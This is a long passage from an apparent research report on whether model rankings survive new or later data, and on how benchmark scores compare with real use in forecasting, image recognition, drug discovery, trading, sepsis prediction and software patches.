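The models' ranking also depends on the form of the question. Among nine models that Lee and colleagues examined closely, GPT-5.1 was best at giving probabilities for events, while OpenAI's older o3 was best at forecasting quantities such as the number of cities. Both kinds of forecast covered the same worlds and used the same reports, so neither drift nor leakage explains the difference.

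### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Epidemic forecasting is a much higher-stakes test, in which many teams forecast the same quantities every week. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths from more than 90 research groups and combined them into a single forecast, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published. For most of that time, the combined forecast was the median of the teams' forecasts, with every team weighted equally.

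In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared 27 models that had regularly submitted forecasts of deaths up to October 2021. About two thirds were more accurate overall than a simple baseline, but their accuracy varied a great deal between weeks, states and forecast horizons. Some models ranked near the top or bottom much more often than in the middle. Their forecast ranges were too narrow, so they scored very well when the outcome fell inside the range and very badly when it fell outside.

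The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate, although some individual models produced the best forecast more often. A median ignores how extreme the outlying forecasts are, so one team's bad week has little effect on it. Someone who relied on last month's best model would also have been exposed to its bad weeks.

Giving more weight to teams with better records improves a combined forecast only if their advantage lasts long enough. Suppose two unbiased models make independent errors, with variances of 50 and 100. An equal average has an error variance of 37.5. The best weights, two thirds for the better model and one third for the other, reduce it to 33.3. But if the models swap places after the weights are set, the variance rises to 50. Correct weights reduce the variance by 4.2 and reversed ones increase it by 12.5, so weighting beats an equal average over time only if the past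 order holds more than three quarters of the time.

Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2023) compared such methods on the Hub's forecasts in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States*. They concluded that the equally weighted median was a good choice for public health officials, because teams' relative performance was unstable and their forecasts were sometimes very different from the reported data. Weighting by past performance could help where some teams had consistently done well.

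Metaculus' results show that past scores are useful when the gaps between bots are large. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while a team of the ten with the best scores on other questions scored −0.26. Ranking bots within the leading group added little. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. It therefore helped to use past scores to exclude the weak bots and then combine the strong ones, without trying to identify the best.

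### When the conditions change

A forecaster may lose even a large lead if the task or the process that generates the outcomes changes. When Metaculus added new kinds of question in Q1 2025, its own bot using OpenAI's o1 came first. On the yes-or-no questions alone, the bot did not come first and the ranking was much closer to the previous season's, so the new kinds of question had changed the ranking more than the passing of three months had.

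In an epidemic, a model that extends the current trend does well while cases are rising steadily and badly when they peak. A model that allows for people becoming more cautious may do worse during the rise and better at the peak. A ranking based on six weeks of rising cases would put the first model ahead just before it failed. More forecasts from those six weeks would make the ranking more precise, but no better at predicting which model will do well at the peak.

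Forecasters who do well on other subjects may be less reliable on AI itself. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did. One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. A run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence that success on other subjects doesn't carry over to AI, though some experts doubt that AI poses a special problem.

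For the hospital, a model's record over one calm winter is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in a winter with a new virus. A record that includes earlier disruptions, such as the start of the pandemic or the closure of a nearby emergency department, would be more informative, even with fewer forecasts. If no candidate has such a record, averaging several good models is safer than relying on the current best one.

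## Do rankings survive when a test is repeated on new data?

In the forecasting contests, the competitors and the questions changed every season, so it is hard to tell why the rankings moved. Researchers in image recognition have run a cleaner experiment, keeping the models fixed and changing only the test data. Scores fell on the new data, but the models mostly stayed in the same order, which is the best argument for static test sets.

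### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet test photos for almost ten years, and many suspected that the models had become adapted to those particular photos. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating the original procedure to make a new test set of 10,000 photos. They took photos from the same website, Flickr, and around the same dates, and had paid online workers check the labels as before. They also made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images.

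Accuracy typically fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table shows five of the ImageNet models.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original place | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

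The results lie close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 80% on the old photos would score about 69% on the new ones, and a model that scored 70% would score about 58%, so the better model's lead grows slightly. Later models lost the least accuracy. If researchers had been tuning their models to the old photos, later models should have lost the most, because their developers had more chances to tune them. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed any tuning that raised every model's score equally.

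The new photos were probably harder. Recht and colleagues recorded how many workers agreed that each photo showed the object on its label. When they chose new photos with the same level of agreement as the originals, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. When they chose the photos with the most agreement, it rose by 2.1 points. This small change in how they chose photos moved average accuracy by about 14 points, but the straight-line relationship held for both sets.

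They also give a simple model of why the order might hold. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the photos follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose two classifiers have skills of 1 and 0.5, and every photo has a difficulty of 0. They score 84% and 69%. If the difficulty of every photo rises to 0.5, they score 69% and 50%. No change in μ or σ can reverse their order, because the formula gives each classifier a single skill for all kinds of photo. Real classifiers may be better at some kinds than others, and Recht and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration.

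The new photos in this experiment came from the same period as the old ones, so the results can't show whether the models' rankings would hold as data drifts over time.

### Public and final scores on Kaggle

Kaggle hosts machine learning contests in which participants can submit predictions many times. During the contest they see their score on one part of the test set, and their score on the other part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests to check whether participants were tuning their models to the part that produced the visible score.

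"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" found little sign that reusing test sets had inflated scores in Kaggle contests. In 29 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private test scores was within about two points, even though one contest had over 35,000 submissions. Of the five exceptions, one had split its test set into two parts that differed, and the other four had very little test data, including one that used brain recordings from only seven people.

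The study weakens the argument for live benchmarks that repeated use makes a static test set less reliable, but it does not show that rankings are stable. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study rankings because contestants with nearly equal scores often swap places by chance. Most of the contests also split their test data at random, so both parts covered the same dates.

### How far the straight line extends

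In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same straight-line relationship under many other changes in the data. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on data that differed. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the differing data that a straight line explains, after a rescaling similar to the one in Recht and colleagues' formula.

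| Change in the data | R² |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| Random noise added to CIFAR-10 images | 0.44 |
| Noise with the same statistical pattern as the images | 0.93 |

If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, an R² of 0.984 means that about 96% of randomly chosen pairs of models keep their order. With an R² of 0.44, only about 73% do.

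The satellite result is the most relevant to drift. Miller and colleagues took 162 models trained on images from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 to 2018. Accuracy on the earlier images predicted accuracy on the later ones almost perfectly.

But the relationship did not hold on a medical task, detecting tumours in tissue samples. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95% on samples from a new hospital that stained and photographed its tissue differently. The original scores would have given its staff almost no help in choosing among those models.

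Miller and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the linear relationship holds if the change in the data is unrelated to the models under comparison. It can fail if some models' pretraining data contained information about the change. This is a serious concern for time-series foundation models, given the overlaps described earlier.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels and irrelevant input features can together make the correlation negative, so that the models with the best scores on familiar data do worst on new data. A model has to use irrelevant features to learn the wrong labels, and it makes mistakes when those features change.

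### When a time-based split changes the order

Many static test sets come from a random split, so the days on either side of a test day are often in the training set. Dawid found the same flaw in cross-validation. A time-based split puts every test day after all the training days, as in real use.

In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined how the choice between random and time-based splits affects comparisons of models for tabular data. In such data, each row is a case, such as a loan application, and each column is a fact about it. Among 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks, they found 53 that might change over time, but only 15 of those had the dates needed for a time-based split. So they assembled eight dated datasets, on subjects such as insurance, food delivery and weather, and compared four methods on random and time-based splits of the same size.

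XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had a smaller advantage over neural networks on time-based splits of six datasets than on random splits. TabR, a neural network that looks up similar training rows and uses their outcomes, beat a plain neural network on random splits of two datasets, but did slightly worse on both in the benchmark's main results, which use time-based splits.

A random split probably helps these methods because it gives them training rows from the same dates as the test rows. TabR can look up a delivery from the same afternoon, when traffic was the same. With a time-based split, the most similar delivery may be months old, and its outcome may no longer be a good guide. *TabDivER* (2026) describes the same problem for other methods that look up similar rows. Rubachev and colleagues suspect that XGBoost also uses information from the same dates, but they did not test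 this directly.

The practical effect was modest for XGBoost. It still had the second-best average rank of the 18 methods in the main results, so someone who chose it for its scores on random splits would have chosen well.

Rankings can reverse when neighbouring records are almost identical. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) uses measurements taken every second on a Canadian coast guard ship. With a random split, two methods based on decision trees explained 98% to 99% of the variation in fuel use, and four linear models explained 71% to 80%. When the test set was the last fifth of the records, the linear models did better. The tree-based methods had scored well on the random split by filling in gaps between records in their training data.

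Tree-based methods don't always gain the most from a random split. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026) compares six models that predict when a child in intensive care will switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The table gives each model's AUC on randomly chosen patients and on the latest 20% of patients.

| Model | Random split | Time-based split | Change |
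|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.847 | 0.780 | −0.067 |
| LSTM | 0.838 | 0.743 | −0.095 |
| GRU | 0.836 | 0.753 | −0.083 |
| TCN | 0.836 | 0.739 | −0.097 |
| LightGBM | 0.797 | 0.756 | −0.041 |
| Simple neural network | 0.547 | 0.583 | +0.036 |

The best and worst models kept their places, but LightGBM, which uses decision trees, rose from fifth to second, and the three neural networks designed for sequences (LSTM, GRU and TCN) lost the most. One possible reason is that both splits kept each patient's records together, so the trees could not benefit from near-copies of the test records. LightGBM's lead over GRU is only 0.003, much less than the variation between GRU's training runs.

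Sometimes a random split raises every model's score by nearly the same amount. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of models that predict clicks on advertisements, found that it raised the AUC of three models by 0.0135, 0.0139 and 0.0141, which left their order unchanged. But it affected their calibration unequally. Logistic regression and the neural network DCN-v2 had the same calibration error on the random split, but on the next day's data logistic regression's error was about 30% higher. The random split would therefore have been reliable enough for an advertiser that only needs to rank advertisements, but not for one that sets its bids by the predicted probability. These figures come from one training run and one starting date. With a later starting date, the random split hardly changed AUC.

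These studies don't cover time-series forecasting, where researchers usually hold out the latest data for testing. The closest equivalent for a foundation model is pretraining on related series from the test period, as in the Madrid metro experiment.

### Language models trained on different data

Recent work on image recognition supports the earlier findings. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews two newer image collections, LAIONet and ImageNot. Accuracy on them differs greatly from accuracy on ImageNet, but the ranking of methods is stable. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), citing earlier research, adds that rankings are stable only if all the models learned from the same data, a condition language models don't meet.

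*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that language models ranked differently on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MathQA. When the researchers let every model practise on each task before testing it, the two rankings became much more alike. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from how familiar each model was with each type of problem. Testing after practice compares underlying ability more fairly, but a customer who will use the model without further training may care more about the original scores.

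Rankings hold up better when the new tasks closely resemble the old ones. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) ranks 25 entries on public and held-out tasks. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.87, so about 93% of pairs of entries were in the same order. *SHELF* (2026) ranks 24 models that convert text into numbers for tasks such as search. Its rankings on two collections of real library data had a correlation of 0.958 with each other. For an earlier, smaller set of models, the ranking on the benchmark's synthetic data had correlations of 0.877 and 0.777 with the rankings on the real collections.

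Models can rank differently on the same questions if the prompts change. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its rankings with those of HELM, an established set of language model tests. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but 0.25 on four that required answers in an exact format, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and the paper's did not. The comparison covers just three models, so swapping two adjacent models in a ranking lowers a correlation from 1 to 0.5.

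### Predicting one static score from others

If static tests largely measure the same ability, a few scores should predict the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 language models on 133 benchmarks. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the differences in scores. One tracks general ability, and the other separates models that are relatively good at coding and long documents from those that are relatively good at competition maths and web research.

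Predicting a hidden half of each model's scores from the rest gave a median error of 4.6 points. Using only five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-1, gave a reported median error of 3.93 points. That figure understates the error, because it counts the five known scores as perfect predictions and the five benchmarks were chosen using the same data. A more realistic trial predicted the scores of 27 models using only data on models released earlier, plus five scores from each new model. The median error was 4.83 points, again counting the known scores as perfect.

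Their predictions ranked 83.8% of model pairs correctly, and 92.1% of pairs whose scores were at least five points apart. These figures imply that the predictions were right only slightly more than half the time for closer pairs, though this estimate is rough because both percentages are medians across benchmarks. It suggests that a few static scores can separate strong models from weak ones but are little help in predicting which of two similar models will do better on another test.

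The study measures how well static tests agree with each other, but they could agree closely without predicting performance after deployment. For example, if a developer trained a model on leaked questions from many benchmarks, its high scores on some would correctly predict high scores on the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that running a benchmark can reveal things a predicted score can't, such as where a model fails.

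### Which changes preserve the order?

Rankings survive a change that affects all models alike, but models with close scores can swap places if it affects some more than others. Harder photos and later satellite images seem to have affected all models in much the same way. Removing neighbouring records, changing the prompt format or moving to a hospital with different stains affected some models much more than others. Time can have either effect, so we can't tell from a test set's age alone whether its ranking still holds.

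Leakage or drift could affect time-series foundation models unequally because the models learned from different data, and the leading models are close enough that a small effect could change their order. The hospital could check for this by comparing its candidate models on two sets of its own records, one from before their training cutoffs and one from after. If one model's lead shrinks sharply on the later records, the hospital should not rely on that lead, even though the test can't show whether leakage or drift caused the change.

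## What has been found when test scores were checked against real use?

Studies of drug discovery, trading, medicine and software have compared models' test scores with later results from actual use or something close to it. The later results are usually worse, sometimes much worse.

Change over time is only one possible cause of these gaps, so they are not necessarily evidence for live benchmarks. A model that warns of a dangerous infection may do badly because treatment has changed since its developers collected their data, because it is being used at a hospital with different patients, or because its developers chose a poor definition of the infection. Live testing has a particular advantage only in the first case. A model used at a new hospital needs to be tested there, and a poor definition needs to be replaced, whether or not the test is live.

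### Drug discovery: which test best predicts later accuracy?

Chemists looking for a drug make molecules in rounds and measure properties such as how strongly each one blocks a protein. A model trained on these results predicts the activity of molecules not yet made. Drug companies keep dated records, so they can compare a model's test score with its accuracy on molecules made later.

Sheridan (2013), in *Time-split cross-validation as a method for estimating the goodness of prospective prediction*, tested three ways of choosing a test set from past data. One picks molecules at random, another holds out whole classes of similar molecules, and the third splits the data by time. Sheridan compared the R² from each test with the R² in true prospective prediction. The random test gave an R² that was too high, the test on new classes gave one that was too low, and the time split came closest.

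A random test is too easy because chemists make many close variants of a promising molecule, and some of these end up in the training data. Suppose a model classifies 90% of molecules correctly when the training data contain a close relative, and 60% when they don't. If 90% of the molecules in a random test set have such a relative, the model scores 87%. In a test on new classes, where no molecule has one, it scores 60%. If half of next year's molecules have a relative among those already made, the model will be 75% accurate in use. A time split should come close to this, because a similar share of the latest molecules in the records probably had relatives among the earlier ones.

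This is the most direct evidence on how to choose a test set, and it supports only part of the case for live benchmarks. Splitting the data by date made the test score a better guide to later accuracy. But a test set made this way is still static, and a company can build one from its existing records without waiting for new outcomes.

*SIMPD* (2023) found a similar pattern in 138 drug projects at Novartis, with 207,172 measurements. Models usually had a higher AUC on random test molecules than on the latest 20%. Scores on molecules with few close relatives tended to be too low, although in some projects they were still higher than scores on the later molecules. The researchers treated the time split as the correct standard, so their results depend on Sheridan's finding that a time split is a good standard.

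They also argue that the order of the work matters more than the dates. Chemists use the results of each round to design the next, so later molecules tend to be larger, more complex and more active. Data from routine measurements, such as solubility, which companies run on molecules from many projects, show much weaker trends over time, so a randomly chosen test set is less misleading there.

Almendra and Falcao (2026), in *Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation*, tried to separate the effect of testing on later molecules from the effect of testing on molecules with no close relatives in the training data. They trained four types of model on 14 public datasets to classify molecules as active or inactive. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing.

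| Test molecules | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.72 |
| Random, reduced to the same number as in the next row | 0.73 |
| Random, without close relatives of training molecules | 0.48 |
| From later years | 0.19 |
| From later years, without close relatives of training molecules | 0.15 |

Removing close relatives from the random test lowered the score by 0.24, but testing on later molecules lowered it by 0.53, so a lack of relatives doesn't explain the whole drop. None of the four model types consistently avoided the drop.

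However, the later molecules may also belong to different projects. The data come from ChEMBL, a public database that draws on published papers, and *SIMPD* points out that these papers often come from different research groups. A company that continues one project might see a much smaller fall.

*De Novo Prediction of Drug Targets and Candidates* also shows that scores can fall even without splitting the data by date. The study tested methods that predict which proteins a molecule will act on, using a precision score between 0 and 1. The median was 0.60 when the researchers held out one case at a time, 0.37 when they held out a tenth of the data, and 0.10 on interactions published later. Nearly half of the fall from 0.60 to 0.10 therefore appeared before the data was split by date.

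The choice of test can also change which model looks best. *Modeling Industrial ADMET Data with Multitask Networks* (Kearnes, Goldman and Pande, 2016) used 22 datasets from Vertex Pharmaceuticals, with about 280,000 measurements. Random forest, which combines many decision trees, beat logistic regression on random tests, but on time splits its median AUC was 0.719 and logistic regression's was 0.758. The reversal is weak evidence, because logistic regression didn't win on enough of the datasets for its lead on time splits to be statistically significant.

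A time split can also be too easy a test for some purposes. *Most Ligand-Based Classification Benchmarks Reward Memorization Rather than Generalization* (2017) points out that chemists often make variants of their best molecules so far, so the active molecules after the cutoff are often similar to those before it. This is a fair test for a company that will keep making variants, but it will overstate the model's accuracy for one searching among unfamiliar molecules.

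Kearnes (2020, *Pursuing a Prospective Perspective*) objects that a time split shows how a model will perform only "if it is never used in the decision-making process". Chemists who use a model will make different molecules than they would have without it. If they choose those with the highest predicted activity, for example, they will tend to pick ones the model has overrated. To measure this effect, a company has to let the model help choose which molecules to make.

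### Trading: how well do backtests predict returns?

Past scores have been much less useful in trading. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 trading algorithms written on Quantopian, a website for developing and backtesting them. Each algorithm had at least six months of later results. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much returns vary.

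The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. If the ratios are roughly bell-shaped, the algorithm with the better backtest in a random pair would also have performed better later at most about 55% of the time. A machine learning model that combined many features of each backtest explained 17% of the variation, so the backtests contained useful information that the Sharpe ratio did not capture.

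Markets may have changed after the backtests, but the results suggest that repeated backtesting also contributed to the gap between backtest and later performance. The gap was larger for algorithms that had been backtested more often. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that trying a fairly small number of variants and keeping the best can easily produce an impressive backtest.

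If ten worthless trading strategies are each tested on one year of data, their annual Sharpe ratios will vary by luck with a standard deviation of about 1, and the best ratio will be about 1.5 on average. With 100 strategies, the best will be about 2.5. Recording trades in advance would prevent this kind of selection, but so would a final test on past data that nobody had used while choosing the strategy.

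Six months is also a short time to judge a strategy. Luck over that period gives the Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.7, even those true ratios would explain only about 20% of the variation in later results. The backtests explained far less than that, but part of their apparent failure was due to noise in the later results.

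In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) gave 21 language models daily prices and news from current markets from 18 August to 24 October 2025, a period they count as 50 trading days. Each model divided its money among 15 American stocks and cash in simulated trades. In a separate test, it bet on ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Return on stocks | Return on Polymarket |
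|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.25% | −33.69% |
| o3 | 6.04% | −54.84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.15% | 1.63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.63% | 20.54% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 1.78% | −57.62% |

Yu and colleagues compared the returns with scores from LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The rank correlation was 0.054 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket. They conclude that a gap exists between static evaluation and real-world competence.

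The results don't support that conclusion well, because LMArena keeps collecting votes on new questions from its users and so isn't a static test set. The more obvious difference is the task, since an answer that people like may not contain a profitable trade. The correlations are also very imprecise because they are based on only 21 models. Their 95% intervals are roughly −0.4 to 0.5 for stocks and −0.7 to 0.1 for Polymarket.

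The stock-trading and Polymarket tests were both live and covered the same weeks, but the models' Sharpe ratios in one had almost no correlation with those in the other. Live stock-trading scores would therefore have been little help in choosing a model to bet on Polymarket.

The stock returns may also reflect very little skill. Yu and colleagues delayed the models' decisions to test whether they were random, since delaying random decisions should not lower returns. Delays lowered returns by about 2% on Polymarket, but a two-day delay raised stock returns very slightly.

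Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found more direct evidence of luck by replaying a rally, a bear market and a crash in American markets. The replay showed each headline only after the minute it was published, and Wang checked every run for information from the future. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. That is more than the 4.5 points between the best and worst of the 21 models on stocks in *LiveTradeBench*, although the two studies covered different periods.

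In Wang's 91 runs of six models, none had a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain. The stocks the models chose did no better than random stocks from the same sectors. A live contest can run each trading day only once, but a backtest can be repeated with many seeds and in several kinds of market, which makes luck easier to detect.

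### Medicine: the Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a deployed medical model is that of Epic's model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed it to warn staff about patients at risk. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital.

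*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* recounts an evaluation in which a sepsis prediction model had an AUC of only 0.63. The model identified 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

The model may have become outdated, since Epic developed it with data from 2013 to 2015 and the Michigan patients were in hospital in 2018 and 2019. But Epic's data also came from other hospitals, and Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from Epic. A single comparison can't show how much each of these differences affected the result.

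Later studies suggest that results depend heavily on the hospital and the scoring method. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, that version used the same fixed formula at every hospital, so differences in the model can't explain the range.

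The scoring method matters because the model keeps updating its prediction during a patient's stay. Many studies evaluate the model using its highest prediction for each patient. Suppose the model predicts a low risk for two days, doctors diagnose sepsis and start treatment, and the predicted risk then rises. If the study includes predictions made after the diagnosis, the highest one counts as a success, although it came too late to help. A live test that used the same rule would have the same flaw.

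In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which it trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is much better than the Michigan result, but Epic had also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, so we can't tell which change helped. Results still varied widely between the health systems, and most warnings were false. The researchers recommend that every institution test the model on its own patients.

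Another sepsis tool, TREWS, had an AUC of 0.97 in internal tests and 0.88 in a prospective study at five hospitals, according to the review *Transforming sepsis management*. The drop is a reason not to rely on internal scores, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of time from that of the hospitals either.

Researchers can isolate the effect of time by testing a model on later patients at the same hospital, which *Prognosis and prognostic research* calls temporal validation. The pandemic provided an unplanned example when Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's model in April 2020 because changes in the hospital's patients were causing spurious alerts (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*).

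The model and the hospital had stayed the same, so this failure was due to the passage of time. Weekly scoring would have revealed it, but no test on patients from 2019 could have.

### Software: would anyone accept the code?

Coding benchmarks provide an example in which time played no part. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and automated tests check whether it works. In real projects, a patch must also satisfy the maintainers, who decide what goes into the code.

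For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI patches without telling them who or what had written them. The patches addressed 95 problems and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. A check on 27 problems supported this, as the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them.

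The share of the models' patches that maintainers would have accepted was 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. But maintainers don't always agree with each other, and when they reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

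The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it depends on few human patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points.

Some patches that passed the tests didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. These flaws could affect the choice between models with similar test scores. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

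The maintainers reviewed the same patches that had been tested, in a copy of the project from the time of the original problem, so neither drift nor leakage can explain the gap. They were deciding whether they wanted the code in their project, which is a different question from whether it passed certain checks. A live benchmark with new problems every week would have the same gap if it used the same kind of tests.

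Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject another that works equally well. Using new problems doesn't solve this either, because their tests may have the same flaw.

The maintainers' review only approximated real use. A human developer whose patch is rejected can usually revise it after feedback, but the models had one attempt. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the code quality problems. The maintainers also lacked some of the automatic checks they normally use, and METR told them to ignore whether a patch included its own tests, which made the review more lenient.

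METR's results provide little evidence that test scores were becoming a worse guide over time. Maintainers' acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level. It shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that had been the best at their release, and on one of the three projects, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

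The newest of the study's five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and developers have since replaced all five. METR cautions that later models may give different results. The gap could narrow if code quality keeps improving, since that was the main improvement METR found from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An earlier METR study came closer to measuring usefulness in practice. In early 2025, it found that open-source developers took longer to finish their work when they used AI. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Those tools are now out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But a team that wants to know whether a new model will save time still needs to measure how long its developers take with and without it, including time spent correcting the model's code.

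## What can a live benchmark not tell you?

A live benchmark tests models on data that its organisers chose, and nobody acts on the forecasts. A hospital that deploys a model has different data, its staff respond to the predictions, and the provider may change the model a month later. A model with good live scores may still be unreliable at the hospital for any of these reasons.

### Data unlike the user's

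Emergency visits rise with flu, heatwaves and icy pavements, so a model's success at forecasting GitHub activity in Impermanent is weak evidence that it can forecast those visits, even if the data is recent. Impermanent also gives each model only the past values of the series it is forecasting, so the results can't show how well a model would use a weather forecast or a calendar of school holidays, both of which the hospital has.

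The best model can differ even between closely related series. In the 2025 replay reported in *TS-Arena*, Chronos-Bolt had the highest rating on Germany's 15-minute electricity consumption, and TiRex had the highest on its generation. The ratings imply that Chronos-Bolt would beat TiRex in about 69% of rounds on consumption and lose about 71% on generation. TiRex ranks higher overall, so a company that forecasts consumption would probably pick the worse of the two if it relied on the overall ranking.

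Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, advises organisations to run rolling-origin tests on their own data instead of relying on a vendor's or public leaderboard. The hospital could use two years of counts as history, issue a seven-day forecast every Sunday of the third year, and compare its candidates over 52 weeks. Hyndman recommends including a well-tuned statistical method, because studies often compare foundation models with badly implemented statistical methods. Running costs and delays also matter, so a model with a slightly lower MASE may be a poor choice if it takes ten times as long to run.

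These tests take an analyst's time. The hospital's own counts are probably not in any training set, but Hyndman warns that indirect leakage is still possible. If a candidate model's training data ended six months ago, only about 26 of the 52 weeks are safe from leakage, which may be too few to tell similar models apart.

### Rare events and costly errors

A few months of live results contain few emergencies. An event that happens at random, once every two years on average, has a 22% chance of occurring in any given six months.

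Even if a rare event occurs during a live benchmark, the average error can hide a model's failure to predict it. Suppose model A underestimates demand at a hospital by 5 patients on each of 30 days, while model B underestimates it by 2 on 29 days and by 60 on the remaining day. B has the lower average error, 3.9 patients against 5. But if the hospital can cope with 10 unexpected patients, only B's errors would leave it short of staff.

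Garza and colleagues summarise each group of series by its median score, so a model could fail badly on nearly half the series in a group and still score well. They also report average ranks, but these don't show how large a failure was.

Users can score forecasts by what the errors would cost them. If being one place short costs the hospital five times as much as having one place idle, it should prepare enough places to have a 5/6 (83%) chance of meeting demand, and compare models on how well they forecast that number. Such a score depends heavily on a few busy days, so telling models apart takes longer. The hospital could add past crises to the test, but a foundation model may have trained on other data from the pandemic, which would make it look better prepared for a new virus than it is.

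### Forecasting scores that may not carry over

Besides warning about leakage, Paleka and colleagues argue that even a sound score on a benchmark for language-model forecasters may be weak evidence of forecasting ability in the real world. Much of this argument applies to live tests.

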